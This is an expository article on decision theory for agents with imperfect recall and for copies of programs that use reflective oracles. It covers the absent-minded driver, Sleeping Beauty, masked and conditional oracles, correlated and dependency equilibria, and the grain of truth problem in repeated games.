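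An agent may not be able to tell from its observation which state it is in. Taylor weights each possible state by the expected number of times the agent visits it, which is known as the *self-indication assumption*. Suppose experimenters toss a fair coin and put Sleeping Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between wakings. The heads waking, the first tails waking and the second tails waking are equally frequent on average, so the self-indication assumption gives each a credence of 1/3. Beauty's credence in heads is therefore 1/3. *Thirders* accept this answer, while *halfers* think her credence should stay at 1/2.

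Piccione and Rubinstein, who used the same weights for the driver, describe a bet that can lose halfers money. At every waking, someone offers Beauty a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halfer who looks at each bet separately expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But after tails she loses twice, so the experiment costs her 45 cents on average. A thirder expects to lose 30 cents on each bet and declines.

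Now let N(*s*) be the expected number of visits to state *s* under a policy. Let Q(*s*, *a*) be the expected utility of taking action *a* once in state *s* and following the policy on every other occasion. For each observation, the agent adds up

N(*s*) × Q(*s*, *a*)

over all the states where it would make that observation. A policy is consistent with causal decision theory if it uses only actions that make this total as high as possible. Taylor's theorem states that every policy that is optimal in advance meets this condition.

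To see why, suppose an optimal policy sometimes takes action *a* after some observation, even though action *b* has a higher total. Moving a small probability ε from *a* to *b* adds about ε × (Q(*s*, *b*) − Q(*s*, *a*)) to the expected utility on each visit to a state *s* with that observation, and there are N(*s*) such visits on average. Changing the action on two visits in the same run has an effect proportional to ε², which is negligible when ε is small enough. The expected utility therefore increases overall, so the original policy was not optimal.

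Piccione and Rubinstein proved essentially the same result for their decision problems in 1997, also by differentiating the payoff. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that the weighted value of a single deviation equals the partial derivative of the advance payoff. For the driver, 4 − 6*p* is the derivative of 4*p* − 3*p*².

The proof assumes that the agent randomises independently on each visit. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the theorem to agents whose behaviour is linked in more complicated ways, and show that the extension still needs this assumption. For example, the best policy for the driver with a fixed seed is to continue every time, but at *p* = 1 the causal gain from continuing is 4 − 6 = −2, so causal reasoning favours leaving.

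### Why some consistent policies are bad

The converse of Taylor's theorem is false. A policy can be consistent with causal decision theory without being optimal in advance, because a small change may not improve a policy even when a large one would.

Wei Dai gave an example in the comments on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, an online essay that builds on Taylor's result. Suppose the driver gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for passing both. She should always continue. But suppose her policy is always to leave. She then knows that she is at the first exit, since she never gets further. If she continued this once, she would leave at the next exit and get 0 instead of 1, so she has no reason to deviate. Dai considers this reasoning "obviously crazy".

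If she continues with probability *p*, her advance payoff is 1 − *p* + 2*p*² and her causal gain from continuing is 4*p* − 1. Three policies are consistent: always leaving, which earns 1; always continuing, which earns 2; and continuing with probability 1/4, which makes her indifferent and earns 7/8. The randomising policy is the worst one available. An oracle adapted to these payoffs could have any of the three as a solution, just as the machine that repeats the oracle's answer about itself had three solutions.

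An agent can avoid bad consistent policies by comparing whole policies in advance, but this may be hard to compute. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues note that finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is NP-hard, so no one knows an efficient method that works in every case. On their test problems, a commercial solver that searches for the best policy solved only tiny instances. Methods that improve a policy in small steps worked on much larger ones, but they look only for policies that pass the causal test.

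### Oesterheld's and Schwarz's alternatives

Caspar Oesterheld proposed an evidential counterpart to Taylor's result. In evidential decision theory, an agent judges an option by what it would expect if it learned that it had chosen that option. When the driver considers continuing with probability *p*, she therefore assumes that she uses the same *p* at the other exit. Oesterheld combined this with a version of the *self-sampling assumption*, which divides the probability of each complete history equally among the agent's visits in it.

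| History | Probability | Credence for each visit | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at the first exit | 1 − *p* | 1 − *p*, one visit | 0 |
| Continues, then leaves | *p*(1 − *p*) | *p*(1 − *p*)/2, two visits | 4 |
| Continues twice | *p*² | *p*²/2, two visits | 1 |

Multiplying each visit's credence by the payoff and adding the results gives 4*p* − 3*p*², the same as the advance payoff. Dividing a history's probability between two visits does not change the total, because both visits count towards it. The driver therefore chooses *p* = 2/3. In Dai's example, she compares a payoff of 1 for always leaving with 2 for always continuing, and continues.

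Halfers who reason evidentially also avoid the bet on Sleeping Beauty's coin. If Beauty accepts at one waking, she should expect to accept at the other, so she calculates that she would lose $2 if the coin landed tails, and she declines. The bet is dangerous only for halfers who reason causally.

Oesterheld's method can still fail when the agent has to coordinate its actions across different observations. Suppose an agent picks left or right twice. At the second pick, it knows that it has already picked once but has forgotten which way. It gets 2 for picking right both times, 1 for left both times and 0 otherwise. If its policy is to pick left both times, it can't gain by changing only one pick. *CDT=EDT=UDT* originally treated Taylor's causal rule, Oesterheld's evidential rule and a form of advance planning as equivalent. A correction now follows Dai in ranking them by how well they coordinate,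 with advance planning first, the evidential rule second and the causal rule third.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that finding a policy that satisfies the stronger evidential rule is NP-hard, while gradient methods can find policies that satisfy the causal rule. The two rules agree about agents that are not absentminded.

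In the draft paper *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) also blames the paradox on thirder credences. Schwarz objects that the driver values her policy at 4/3 in the bar but at 8/5 when she reaches an exit, although she has learned nothing new. Her valuation rises because the thirder's weights count a trip twice if it includes both exits, and those trips have better outcomes. A halfer driver's valuation doesn't change, because her credence that she continues at the first exit stays at *p*.

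Keeping this credence fixed forces the halfer to let her credence about a future coin toss differ from its known chance. Suppose the driver uses a coin that has a 2/3 chance of telling her to continue. When she reaches an exit, the halfer divides her credence equally among three possibilities: she is at the first exit and will leave, she is at the first exit and will continue, or she is at the second exit. If someone tells her that this is the first exit, she rules out the last possibility and has a credence of 1/2 that she will continue. But she hasn't yet tossed the coin for that exit, and she knows that its chance of telling her to continue is 2/3. The halfer needs this mismatch to keep the value of the plan constant, which is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks that policies contain chances. In *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015), Schwarz finds that the four combinations of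 halfer or thirder credences with causal or evidential decision theory each give a different solution to the driver's problem.

Schwarz's draft also objects that the solution of Aumann and colleagues works only for special payoffs, and claims that no coin meets their conditions if the first exit leads to a motel worth 1. In fact, a fair coin meets them. If the driver continues with probability 1/2 at the other exit, her credence that she is at the first exit is 2/3, and leaving and continuing are both worth 2. Taylor's theorem guarantees such a solution whenever an optimal policy exists. A stronger objection in the draft is that the conditions give the driver no way to rank other coins if she doesn't have the best one. She can rank them by comparing their advance payoffs.

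### Two copies that must choose differently

Two copies of an agent that act at the same time are in much the same position as a driver who cannot tell two exits apart. Piccione and Rubinstein note that imperfect recall can also describe an organisation of many agents who share the same goals and instructions.

Suppose two copies of an agent are in the same information state and each outputs 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if their outputs differ and 0 if they match. If they share a deterministic policy, they always match and earn 0. If each independently outputs 1 with probability *p*, they differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Their average payoff is therefore highest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals 1/2.

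Causal reasoning leads to the same policy, even though each copy treats its own choice as not affecting the other's. If a copy holds fixed the other's probability *p* of outputting 1, then outputting 1 succeeds with probability 1 − *p* and outputting 0 succeeds with probability *p*. Every copy should therefore output 0 if *p* is above 1/2 and 1 if it is below, so the only fixed point is *p* = 1/2.

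In the oracle construction, E samples the other copy's output, *b*, by calling O(E, 1/2). Outputting 1 is worth 1 − *b* and outputting 0 is worth *b*, so E returns 1 with probability ((1 − *b*) − *b* + 1)/2 = 1 − *b*. E therefore outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer about itself. This makes E, an agent that wants to differ from its copy, exactly the liar program with threshold 1/2, whose self-reference had seemed paradoxical.

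Radford Neal shows in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* that the best probability depends on the payoffs. Twenty people each draw a ball from an urn, which is equally likely to contain 18 green balls and 2 red ones or the reverse. Everyone with a green ball decides whether to accept a bet for the whole group. If they all accept, the group wins $3 for each red ball and loses $1 for each green one. If anyone refuses, no money changes hands.

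If everyone with a green ball always accepts, the group wins $20 on average. If they each accept with probability *p* instead, the average is 26*p*² − 6*p*¹⁸ dollars, which peaks at about $21.09 when *p* is 0.9553. Randomising helps because the bet loses money when 18 people have green balls, and that is also when someone is more likely to refuse. At the best probability, each person expects the same from accepting as from refusing. A commenter pointed out that this indifference follows from the result about causal decision theory and the self-indication assumption.

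Neal argues that the best policy is incompatible with thinking that all the people should act the same way, as if they were exact copies. This is true if copies must take the same action, but they could follow the policy if each randomized independently with the same probability, 0.9553.

### Sharing a policy and sharing a seed

A policy gives the probability of each action on a single occasion, but in these cases the payoff depends on the actions taken on several occasions. In the game of choosing differently, two copies that each output 1 with probability 1/2 earn 1/2 on average if they toss separate coins, 0 if they share one toss, and 1 if a device gives one copy a random bit and the other the opposite bit. An observer who saw only one of the copies could not tell which arrangement was in use.

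A modeller must therefore specify whether repeated situations share a policy, a seed or both. The absent-minded driver needs the same policy at both exits but a different draw at each. The agent that must make two matching but unpredictable picks needs the same seed for both. It could use a different policy for each pick with that seed, for example if the left and right controls were reversed the second time. Two programs restored from the same saved file may share both, if the file includes the state of their random number generator.

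Such a generator computes each number from an internal state, which it then updates. If the driver's lapse of memory also resets the generator, she gets the same number at both exits and can't get home. If the generator keeps running, she gets a different number at each exit, but a driver who could read its state might work out how many numbers it had produced. She would then know which exit she was at and could earn 4 on every trip. Piccione and Rubinstein rule this out by assuming that the agent has no external device for keeping track of what it forgets. An oracle with fresh randomness meets that condition, because each answer carries no information about whether the driver has called it before.

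## Whether one copy's choice bears on another copy's choice

In the game that rewarded the two copies for choosing differently, each copy treated the other's behaviour as given, and this led them to the best policy for copies that randomise independently. The same reasoning gives poor results when copies would gain by acting alike.

### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

AXRP's *49*, a 2026 podcast interview with Caspar Oesterheld, uses a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player either takes $1 or gives the other player $3. If both give, each gets $3, and if both take, each gets $1. If only one takes, that player gets $4 and the other gets nothing. A player gets $1 more by taking than by giving, whatever the other player does.

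Suppose two copies play this game, each running the causal program A = O(E, 1/2), where an output of 1 means take and 0 means give. Let *x* be the probability that the oracle returns 1. E changes the agent's own output, while the other copy makes its own call as usual. Taking is therefore worth 1 + 3(1 − *x*) dollars and giving is worth 3(1 − *x*). Dividing by $4 to keep utilities between 0 and 1 gives a difference of 1/4 for every value of *x*, so

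probability that E returns 1 = (1/4 + 1)/2 = 5/8.

The oracle must return 1 with certainty, and both copies take. This agrees with the theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues, since taking is the only Nash equilibrium. Yet each copy earns 3 − 2*x* dollars when both use the same *x*, so both would earn more with a lower *x*, up to $3 when *x* is 0. The copies share *x*, but E never evaluates a change to it.

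At this equilibrium, the copies have the same distribution over actions and are certain to take the same action, but neither fact leads them to cooperate. When E considers giving, it still assumes that its copy takes. One can therefore make three separate assumptions about copies: that they have the same distribution over actions, that they always take the same action, and that their actions depend on each other, so that anyone who imagines changing one must also change the other. Whether copies should cooperate depends on the third assumption.

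Under evidential decision theory, this dependence may seem to come from the shared distribution alone. Suppose an evidential agent thinks *x* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Taking is evidence that *x* is 0.9, so if the agent takes, it expects its copy to give with probability 0.18 and values taking at $1.54. If it gives, that probability is 0.82 and it values giving at $2.46, so it chooses to give.

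But an agent with a reflective oracle can find *x* by binary search. Once it knows *x*, its own draw is no evidence about its copy's independent draw, and taking is worth $1 more again. Learning its own policy therefore removes its reason to cooperate, unless it treats *x* itself as the thing it is choosing, as Oesterheld's version of the absent-minded driver did.

### Masked oracles

Jessica Taylor posted an early draft on the link between oracles and Nash equilibria, *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria* (jessicata, 2015). Soon afterwards, Taylor pointed out that agents using these oracles betray their own copies, and proposed *masked oracles* as a possible remedy. A masked oracle behaves like the original except on one chosen query, where it returns 1 with whatever probability the modeller sets.

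The new E runs the whole world twice, once with every call to the agent's query (E, 1/2) returning 1 and once with every such call returning 0. In the first run of the prisoner's dilemma, both copies take and get a utility of 1/4 each. In the second, both give and get 3/4 each. E then returns 1 with probability (1/4 − 3/4 + 1)/2 = 1/4. This is below 1/2, so the real oracle must return 0 and the copies give.

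The method also handles Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or with a visible $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000. In Taylor's model, the prediction is a second call to the agent's own query. A causal agent holds the prediction fixed, takes both the box and the visible money, and ends up with $1,000. An agent that uses masked oracles compares $1,000 with $1 million and takes only the closed box.

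However, the mask affects a copy only if the copy's query has the same text. If the predictor instead asks the oracle about the agent's program A, using the query (A, 1/2), it normally gets the same answer, but the mask does not affect this query. The closed box then has the same contents in both runs, so the agent takes both boxes. Similarly, adding a redundant line to one copy's version of E makes the two copies' queries different. Each copy then masks only its own query, finds that taking is worth $1 more, and takes.

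The oldest solution to the prisoner's dilemma between programs has the same weakness. It is a program that cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Oesterheld notes in the AXRP interview that an extra space in one program is enough to prevent cooperation.

Taylor considered replacing the masked oracle with a reflective oracle that gives the chosen answer, so that the change would carry over to related queries. Sometimes no such oracle exists. For example, if a machine M always outputs 1, no reflective oracle can return 0 for the query (M, 1/2).

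Taylor did not try masked oracles on copies that do better by choosing differently. In the game of choosing differently, the copies match in both masked runs and earn nothing, so E returns 1 with probability (0 − 0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. This is a tie, so the oracle may return 1 with any probability *x*. The copies then earn 2*x*(1 − *x*), which ranges from 0 to 1/2. The causal agent, which did worse in the prisoner's dilemma, reliably earns 1/2 here.

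The method fails because it compares only *x* = 0 with *x* = 1, and all the value lies in between. A mask would likewise give the absent-minded driver the version of E that always sent her to the motel. In both masked runs, copies always take the same action, but they may act differently if they draw separate answers. A mask can also set intermediate probabilities, so an agent could compare them all and pick the best. That would work in all three problems, but it amounts to choosing a policy in advance, and the agent would need some other way to act on the probability it chose.

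### Programs that respond to each other's probabilities

Some decision theorists argue that an agent should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent because doing so makes it more likely that the opponent cooperates too. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld attributes this idea to Douglas Hofstadter, who called it *superrationality*. Stuart Armstrong devised programs that achieve mutual cooperation with an ordinary reflective oracle, without considering hypothetical changes to its answers.

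Each program uses the oracle to find both players' probabilities to within a small error δ. It then checks whether shifting a little probability towards some pair of actions would benefit both players. If so, it plays its action from that pair with probability ε, which is small but much larger than δ, and with the remaining probability it follows the probabilities it found. If not, it always follows the probabilities it found.

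Suppose ε is 0.01 and two such programs find that each gives with probability 0.4. A shift towards mutual giving would help both, so each gives with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.406. If the search was accurate to within 0.001, this contradicts the 0.4. The only consistent probabilities are those at which no small shift would benefit both players.

An opponent that always takes can exploit this program, because the only consistent outcome is for the program to give. Armstrong's revised version therefore switches to its safest strategy whenever it would otherwise get less than that strategy guarantees. A program could also require a larger share than the guaranteed minimum, but two programs that require too much end up taking from each other.

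The programs can also get stuck at a worse outcome. Suppose two hunters each earn 3 for hunting hare. They earn 4 each if both hunt stag, but a lone stag hunter earns nothing. If each hunts stag with probability *s*, each earns 4*s*² + 3(1 − *s*) on average, which falls as *s* rises from 0 to 3/8. If both start by hunting hare, any small increase in *s* makes them worse off, so the programs keep hunting hare.

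Readers who commented on the construction offered no corrections, but Taylor suggested a simpler program for the prisoner's dilemma. It gives outright with probability ε and otherwise gives with the same probability as its opponent, which it learns from the oracle. If two such programs each give with probability *c*, then

*c* = ε + (1 − ε)*c*,

and the only solution is *c* = 1. Against an opponent that always takes, the program gives with probability ε. It is an oracle version of the program from the first section that simulates its opponent and copies the result.

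An opponent that gives with probability *c* against Taylor's program earns

(1 − *c*) + 3(ε + (1 − ε)*c*) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*c*

dollars, so if ε is small, its best plan is always to give. A causal reasoner who had to write a program to face this one would therefore write one that gives. The players' random draws can be completely independent, because what links them is that each policy responds to the other. But this reason to give applies to the person who writes the program. A causal agent that could override its program at the last moment, without changing what the other player finds, would still gain $1 by taking.

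### Players who share a random draw

Fresh randomness makes the players' draws independent. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* removes this independence by selecting a complete oracle at random, with one fixed answer for each machine, so different players' answers can be correlated. Each machine queries the oracle for which of several options has the highest expected value. The distribution over oracles is reflective if every answer that can occur is still the best one given that the oracle returned it.

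In a game, player *i*'s machine queries for the action that is best for player *i*, given the distribution of the other players' answers. The answer works like a private recommendation, and reflectivity means that no player gains by ignoring their recommendation. This is the definition of a *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The post shows that the reflective distributions for these machines correspond one to one with the game's correlated equilibria.

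Correlated equilibria are easier to work with than Nash equilibria. Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, and programs can find approximate ones in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map* adds that the set of correlated equilibria has a closed graph as the payoffs vary. The map from payoffs to correlated equilibria therefore meets the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, so one can look for fixed points in larger problems that contain the game.

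Correlation helps in the game of choosing differently. If the players have separate machines, the oracle can give them opposite answers at random, like the device that gave the copies a payoff of 1 every time, and neither player gains by ignoring the answer it receives. Every correlated equilibrium of this game gives each player an expected payoff of at least 1/2, because a player would ignore any recommendation that was more likely to match the other player's choice than to differ from it.

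In the prisoner's dilemma, a shared random source does not by itself provide the dependence that cooperation requires. A player told to give still gains $1 by taking, whatever the recommendation reveals about the other player, so no correlated equilibrium recommends giving.

The construction cannot represent exact copies that share one machine. To prevent liar paradoxes, it forbids a machine's question from depending on the distribution of that machine's own answer. When two copies use the same machine, one copy's output is the other's answer, so asking which action is best breaks this rule. The modeller has to give the copies separate machines, which may receive different answers.

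### Treating one's own act as evidence

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, has players judge each action by their expected utility conditional on taking it, calculated from the joint distribution of both players' actions. In a *dependency equilibrium*, each player uses only actions that maximise this value. A player in a correlated equilibrium instead compares its recommended action with a deviation that leaves the other player's behaviour unchanged.

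Mutual giving is a dependency equilibrium. Suppose both players give with probability 0.99 and both take with probability 0.01. Giving then goes with a payoff of $3 and taking with a payoff of $1. These values stay the same as the probability of taking shrinks towards zero. (Spohn's definition approaches zero through distributions that give every pair of actions some probability, so one also adds much smaller probabilities for the unequal pairs.)

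Spohn also compares the three kinds of equilibrium in a version of Hawk and Dove. If both players yield, each earns 6. If only one yields, that player earns 2 and the other 7, and if neither yields, both earn nothing. When both players earn the same, the most each can earn is 14/3 in a Nash equilibrium, 21/4 in a correlated equilibrium and 6 in a dependency equilibrium.

Dependency equilibria allow too many outcomes. In matching pennies, they include a distribution in which the pennies always match. Mismatcher loses every round, but neither heads nor tails would do better, because Matcher always plays the same side. An independent coin toss would let Mismatcher win half the time. An agent that could make that toss should not treat the correlation as unavoidable.

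Spohn admits that the players' choices seem to influence each other in a causal loop, but replies that the choices may instead have a common cause. The players can preserve this link, which makes cooperation rational, or break it and defect. When copies share a single draw of the oracle, that draw is a common cause of their choices. If each copy draws its own randomness, their shared program is a common cause of their policies, but nothing links the draws.

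Spohn also discusses the *mirror principle*, which says that people in the same decision situation act in the same way. Some philosophers have used it to argue for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, since both players are in the same situation. In the oracle model, the principle holds for the copies' probability distributions over actions but not for the actions they separately draw, so it does not show that if one copy gives, the other will too.

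### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent that reasons evidentially must also assign a value to actions it is certain not to take. Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018) considers an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, it can't calculate its expected payoff given that it takes the $10, because that requires dividing by the probability of taking the $10, which is zero.

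The result is meaningless, so an oracle asked about it may return any answer. If the answer favours the $5, the agent takes it, just as it was certain it would. An ordinary reflective oracle can therefore lead an evidential agent to keep taking the smaller bill. A causal agent avoids this because it imagines replacing its output with each possible action, which gives every action a definite value.

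Taylor noticed that the bad solution is extremely unstable. If the agent takes the $10 with probability 1/1000, that case contributes $10 × 1/1000 to its overall expected payoff, and dividing by 1/1000 gives exactly $10. The result is the same for a probability of one in a billion, and the calculation fails only when the probability is zero.

A *conditional oracle* uses this fact. It takes two pairs of machines, (*m₁*, *n₁*) and (*m₂*, *n₂*), and reports whether *m₁* is more likely to output 1 given that *n₁* does than *m₂* is given that *n₂* does. An evidential agent uses it to compare how well it expects to do given each of two actions. As in the correlated construction, a complete oracle is drawn at random from a distribution, and the queries are about that distribution.

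Taylor considers distributions that give every possible oracle some positive probability. All the conditional probabilities the agent needs are then defined, and the correct answer is always that the $10 is better. Taylor calls a distribution reflective only if it is the limit of a sequence of such distributions and the correct answers about them also converge to it. (Mixtures of these limits are also allowed, so that Kakutani's theorem applies.) The answer that the $10 is better is certain at every step of the sequence, so it remains certain in the limit. Taylor proves that a reflective distribution exists for any finite set of machines that always halt, and that the agent takes the $10 under every such distribution.

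Game theorists use a similar device, *trembling-hand perfection*, which requires an equilibrium to survive a small chance that players act by mistake. The *mirix stanford report* had already suggested a version for reflective oracles in 2015, with a little noise added to every call. An attempt at the same workshop to define an evidential equilibrium by taking limits allowed cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A commenter then showed that the definition was too weak, since an action could look bad merely because the other player happened to respond badly on the rare occasions when a player took it. The author agreed that the definition was probably wrong, and then also found a fault in the replacement.

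Exact copies that share one draw of a conditional oracle make the same query and get the same answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copies therefore either both give or both take in every nearby distribution, so they must give. In the game that rewards choosing differently, they match every time and earn nothing. If the players make different queries, their answers may differ, and mutual giving and mutual taking can both be equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma.

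The rare cases that make these values meaningful can also mislead the agent. Suppose an agent first either accepts a payoff of 0 or continues, and if it continues, chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. In some nearby distribution, the agent almost always chooses 1/2 at the second step. In the rare oracles where it would choose 1, it accepts 0 at the first step three-quarters of the time. Choosing 1 then appears to be worth 1/4, less than choosing 1/2, however rare these oracles are. In the limit, the agent always continues and then chooses 1/2 instead of 1.

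Taylor acknowledged this failure after publishing the post and called it a serious problem for decisions made in several steps and for groups with a shared goal. The failure weakens the claim that small perturbations supply the right values for untaken actions. They supply the right values for the two bills, where only one choice matters, but with several choices the result also depends on how the mistakes are correlated.

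### Simulations with and without a shared random source

Shared randomness also matters for programs that run each other without an oracle. Cooper and colleagues explain that the earlier design, in which a program either cooperates outright or simulates its opponents, may never finish running with three players because each simulation starts nearly two more on average.

In the new design, a program reads a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the players, including itself, with numbers removed from the start of the sequence. This gives the simulated programs lower counts, so the process ends. The result resembles a repeated game in which a program can see what the others did in earlier rounds and punish them for it.

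Cooper and colleagues prove that if all the programs read the same sequence, the players can get any combination of average payoffs in some equilibrium, as long as a joint distribution over their actions can produce that combination and each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. Game theorists call a result of this kind a *folk theorem*.

The link between one copy's choice and another's no longer holds in full when each program has its own random sequence. In one example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, the first one or two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but if only one does, that isn't enough to stop a defector.

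Suppose all three programs normally cooperate, and pirate 1 switches to a program that defects with probability 3/4. It bases this choice on a random number that stays the same throughout another pirate's simulations, so each of the others sees it either defect in every round or never defect. Each sees the defection with probability 3/4, but independently of what the other sees and of what pirate 1 really does. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability only 9/16. Pirate 1's average payoff is then

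3/4 × (9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 14) + 1/4 × (9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 10) = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 it gets by cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared random source, full cooperation here is out of reach for a broad class of programs that use one another's code only by running it.

With a shared sequence, the other two pirates can see the same defection and hire lawyers together. Pirate 1 could try to hide its choice with private randomness, but the simulations reveal this, and the others can punish that too.

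The prisoner's dilemma between copies does not need this coordination, because each player's payoff is the sum of one amount that depends on its own action and another that depends on the other player's. The expected payoff from taking therefore depends on how often the other player punishes, but not on whether the punishment falls on the same occasions as the taking. For games with payoffs of this kind, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem with independent randomness. Mutual giving pays $3 each, more than the $1 a player can always secure by taking, so copies that can simulate each other can sustain it without shared random numbers.

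## Where the exact probabilities come from

Programs that simulate each other can sample how their opponents tend to play. A player that cannot run its opponent's program has to learn from the opponent's past moves. The usual model of such a learner is a *Bayesian* player. It starts with a *prior*, which assigns a credence to each strategy its opponents might be using, and updates these credences as it watches them play. It acts to maximise its expected utility given its current credences.

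A Bayesian player never needs to randomise, because whatever it believes, some action is at least as good as every other. But matching pennies has no equilibrium in which both players choose definite moves. If Bayesian players learn to play the equilibrium, something other than their own reasoning must make them choose heads half the time, because an indifferent player gains nothing by tossing a coin.

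### The grain of truth problem

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, as long as each player's prior contains a *grain of truth*. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the other players actually use.

A small probability is enough because a Bayesian forecaster can't keep predicting much worse than a hypothesis to which it gives some prior probability. Suppose Matcher gives a prior probability of 1/1000 to the hypothesis that Mismatcher always plays heads, and the hypothesis is true. Matcher must then give a probability of at least 1/1000 to any opening run of heads. That probability is the product of Matcher's forecasts for each round, so every round in which Matcher gives heads a probability of 1/2 or less cuts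 it at least in half. Ten halvings would take it below 1/1000, so there can be at most nine such rounds, however long the game lasts.

It is hard to find priors that meet the condition for every player at once. Each player plays a best reply to a prior over some class of strategies, and that class must include the other player's best reply. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why one can't simply add the missing strategies. Adding Matcher's strategy to Mismatcher's prior changes Mismatcher's beliefs and so may change Mismatcher's best reply to one that Matcher's prior leaves out. Adding this new reply to Matcher's prior may then change Matcher's best reply, and so on. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to priors over it.

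Small classes are easy to find. Wyeth and colleagues describe an example of Kalai and Lehrer's for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed round or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class also includes a strategy that never defects first. Once someone has defected, a player expects defection from then on, so its best reply is to defect too. If it thinks its opponent will probably start defecting in round 50, its best reply may be to start in round 49. These replies all belong to the class. But a player whose prior covers only this class could never learn to predict an opponent that defects every third round.

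There are too many possible strategies to give each a positive probability. Restricting the class to strategies that ordinary programs can follow makes it too small, because an ordinary program generally can't compute a best reply to a mixture of all of them.

### A class that contains its own best replies

Wyeth and colleagues use the class of all strategies that probabilistic machines can follow with access to one particular reflective oracle. One can list these machines, so a prior can give each a positive weight. Some machines fail to halt, which leaves some probability unassigned, but the oracle assigns the rest.

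The players need a forecaster that weighs all these strategies. Let *h* be the history of play so far, and let *w*(π) be the prior weight of strategy π. The forecaster, ζ, gives the next action *a* a probability of at least

the sum over all π of *w*(π) × [π(*h*) / ζ(*h*)] × π(*a* | *h*).

π(*h*) is the probability that π gave to the actions its player has taken so far, and ζ(*h*) is the probability that the forecaster gave them. By Bayes' rule, a strategy gains weight if it has predicted these actions better than the forecaster, and loses weight if worse. The forecaster finds ζ(*h*) by querying the oracle about its own program, so it doesn't have to run itself. If the weights add up to less than 1, the formula leaves some probability unassigned, which the oracle also assigns.

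The forecaster is a machine that uses the oracle, so its forecasts form a strategy ζ in the class. Wyeth and colleagues call ζ *dominant*, meaning that for every strategy π in the class, there is a positive constant *c* such that ζ gives each history at least *c* times the probability that π gives it. (This differs from the usual sense, in which defecting is a dominant strategy in the prisoner's dilemma.) The best reply to ζ is also in the class, because a machine can estimate the value of each action and use an oracle call to make the final choice.

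If every player uses ζ to forecast the others and plays its best reply, each player's prior contains a grain of truth about everyone else. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that, for any ε above zero, there is almost surely a time after which play closely resembles an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. The players must know their own payoffs and see each other's moves, but they don't have to know each other's payoffs or assume that their opponents are rational.

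In repeated matching pennies, players who care very little about future rounds end up choosing heads about half the time.

### How a forecast can be exactly one half

Bayesian players can randomise like this only if their forecasts are exactly right. Suppose Matcher and Mismatcher care only about the current round. If Matcher thinks Mismatcher will play heads with probability 0.5001, it plays heads for certain. Mismatcher has learned to forecast Matcher well, so it expects heads and plays tails. But Matcher has also learned to forecast Mismatcher well, so it should have expected tails. The same contradiction arises for any forecast other than 1/2. Once both players forecast well, each must think the other is exactly as likely to play heads as tails.

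It is hard to see how a learner could reach such a forecast from experience. For example, the earlier rule (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) gives exactly 1/2 only when the numbers of heads and tails are equal.

A simplified example shows how the oracle can bring this about. Suppose Matcher gives a weight of 10% to the strategy Mismatcher is really using. Matcher's other hypotheses together predict heads with probability 0.48. If Mismatcher's true probability of heads is *q*, Matcher's overall forecast is

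0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1*q* = 0.432 + 0.1*q*.

Mismatcher also gives Matcher's true strategy a weight of 10%, and its other hypotheses predict heads with probability 1/2. Both players choose their moves by calling the oracle.

If Matcher's forecast were above 1/2, the oracle would have to make Matcher play heads for certain. Mismatcher's forecast would then be above 1/2, so Mismatcher would play tails, *q* would be 0, and Matcher's forecast would be 0.432, a contradiction. If Matcher's forecast were below 1/2, Matcher would play tails, Mismatcher would play heads, and Matcher's forecast would be 0.532, also a contradiction. The forecast must therefore be exactly 1/2, which requires *q* = 0.68.

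Mismatcher's strategy therefore makes up for the error in Matcher's other hypotheses. The size of this correction depends on the weight Matcher gives to the true hypothesis.

| Matcher's weight on Mismatcher's true strategy | Mismatcher's probability of heads | Matcher's forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.4852 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0.5002 | 0.5 |

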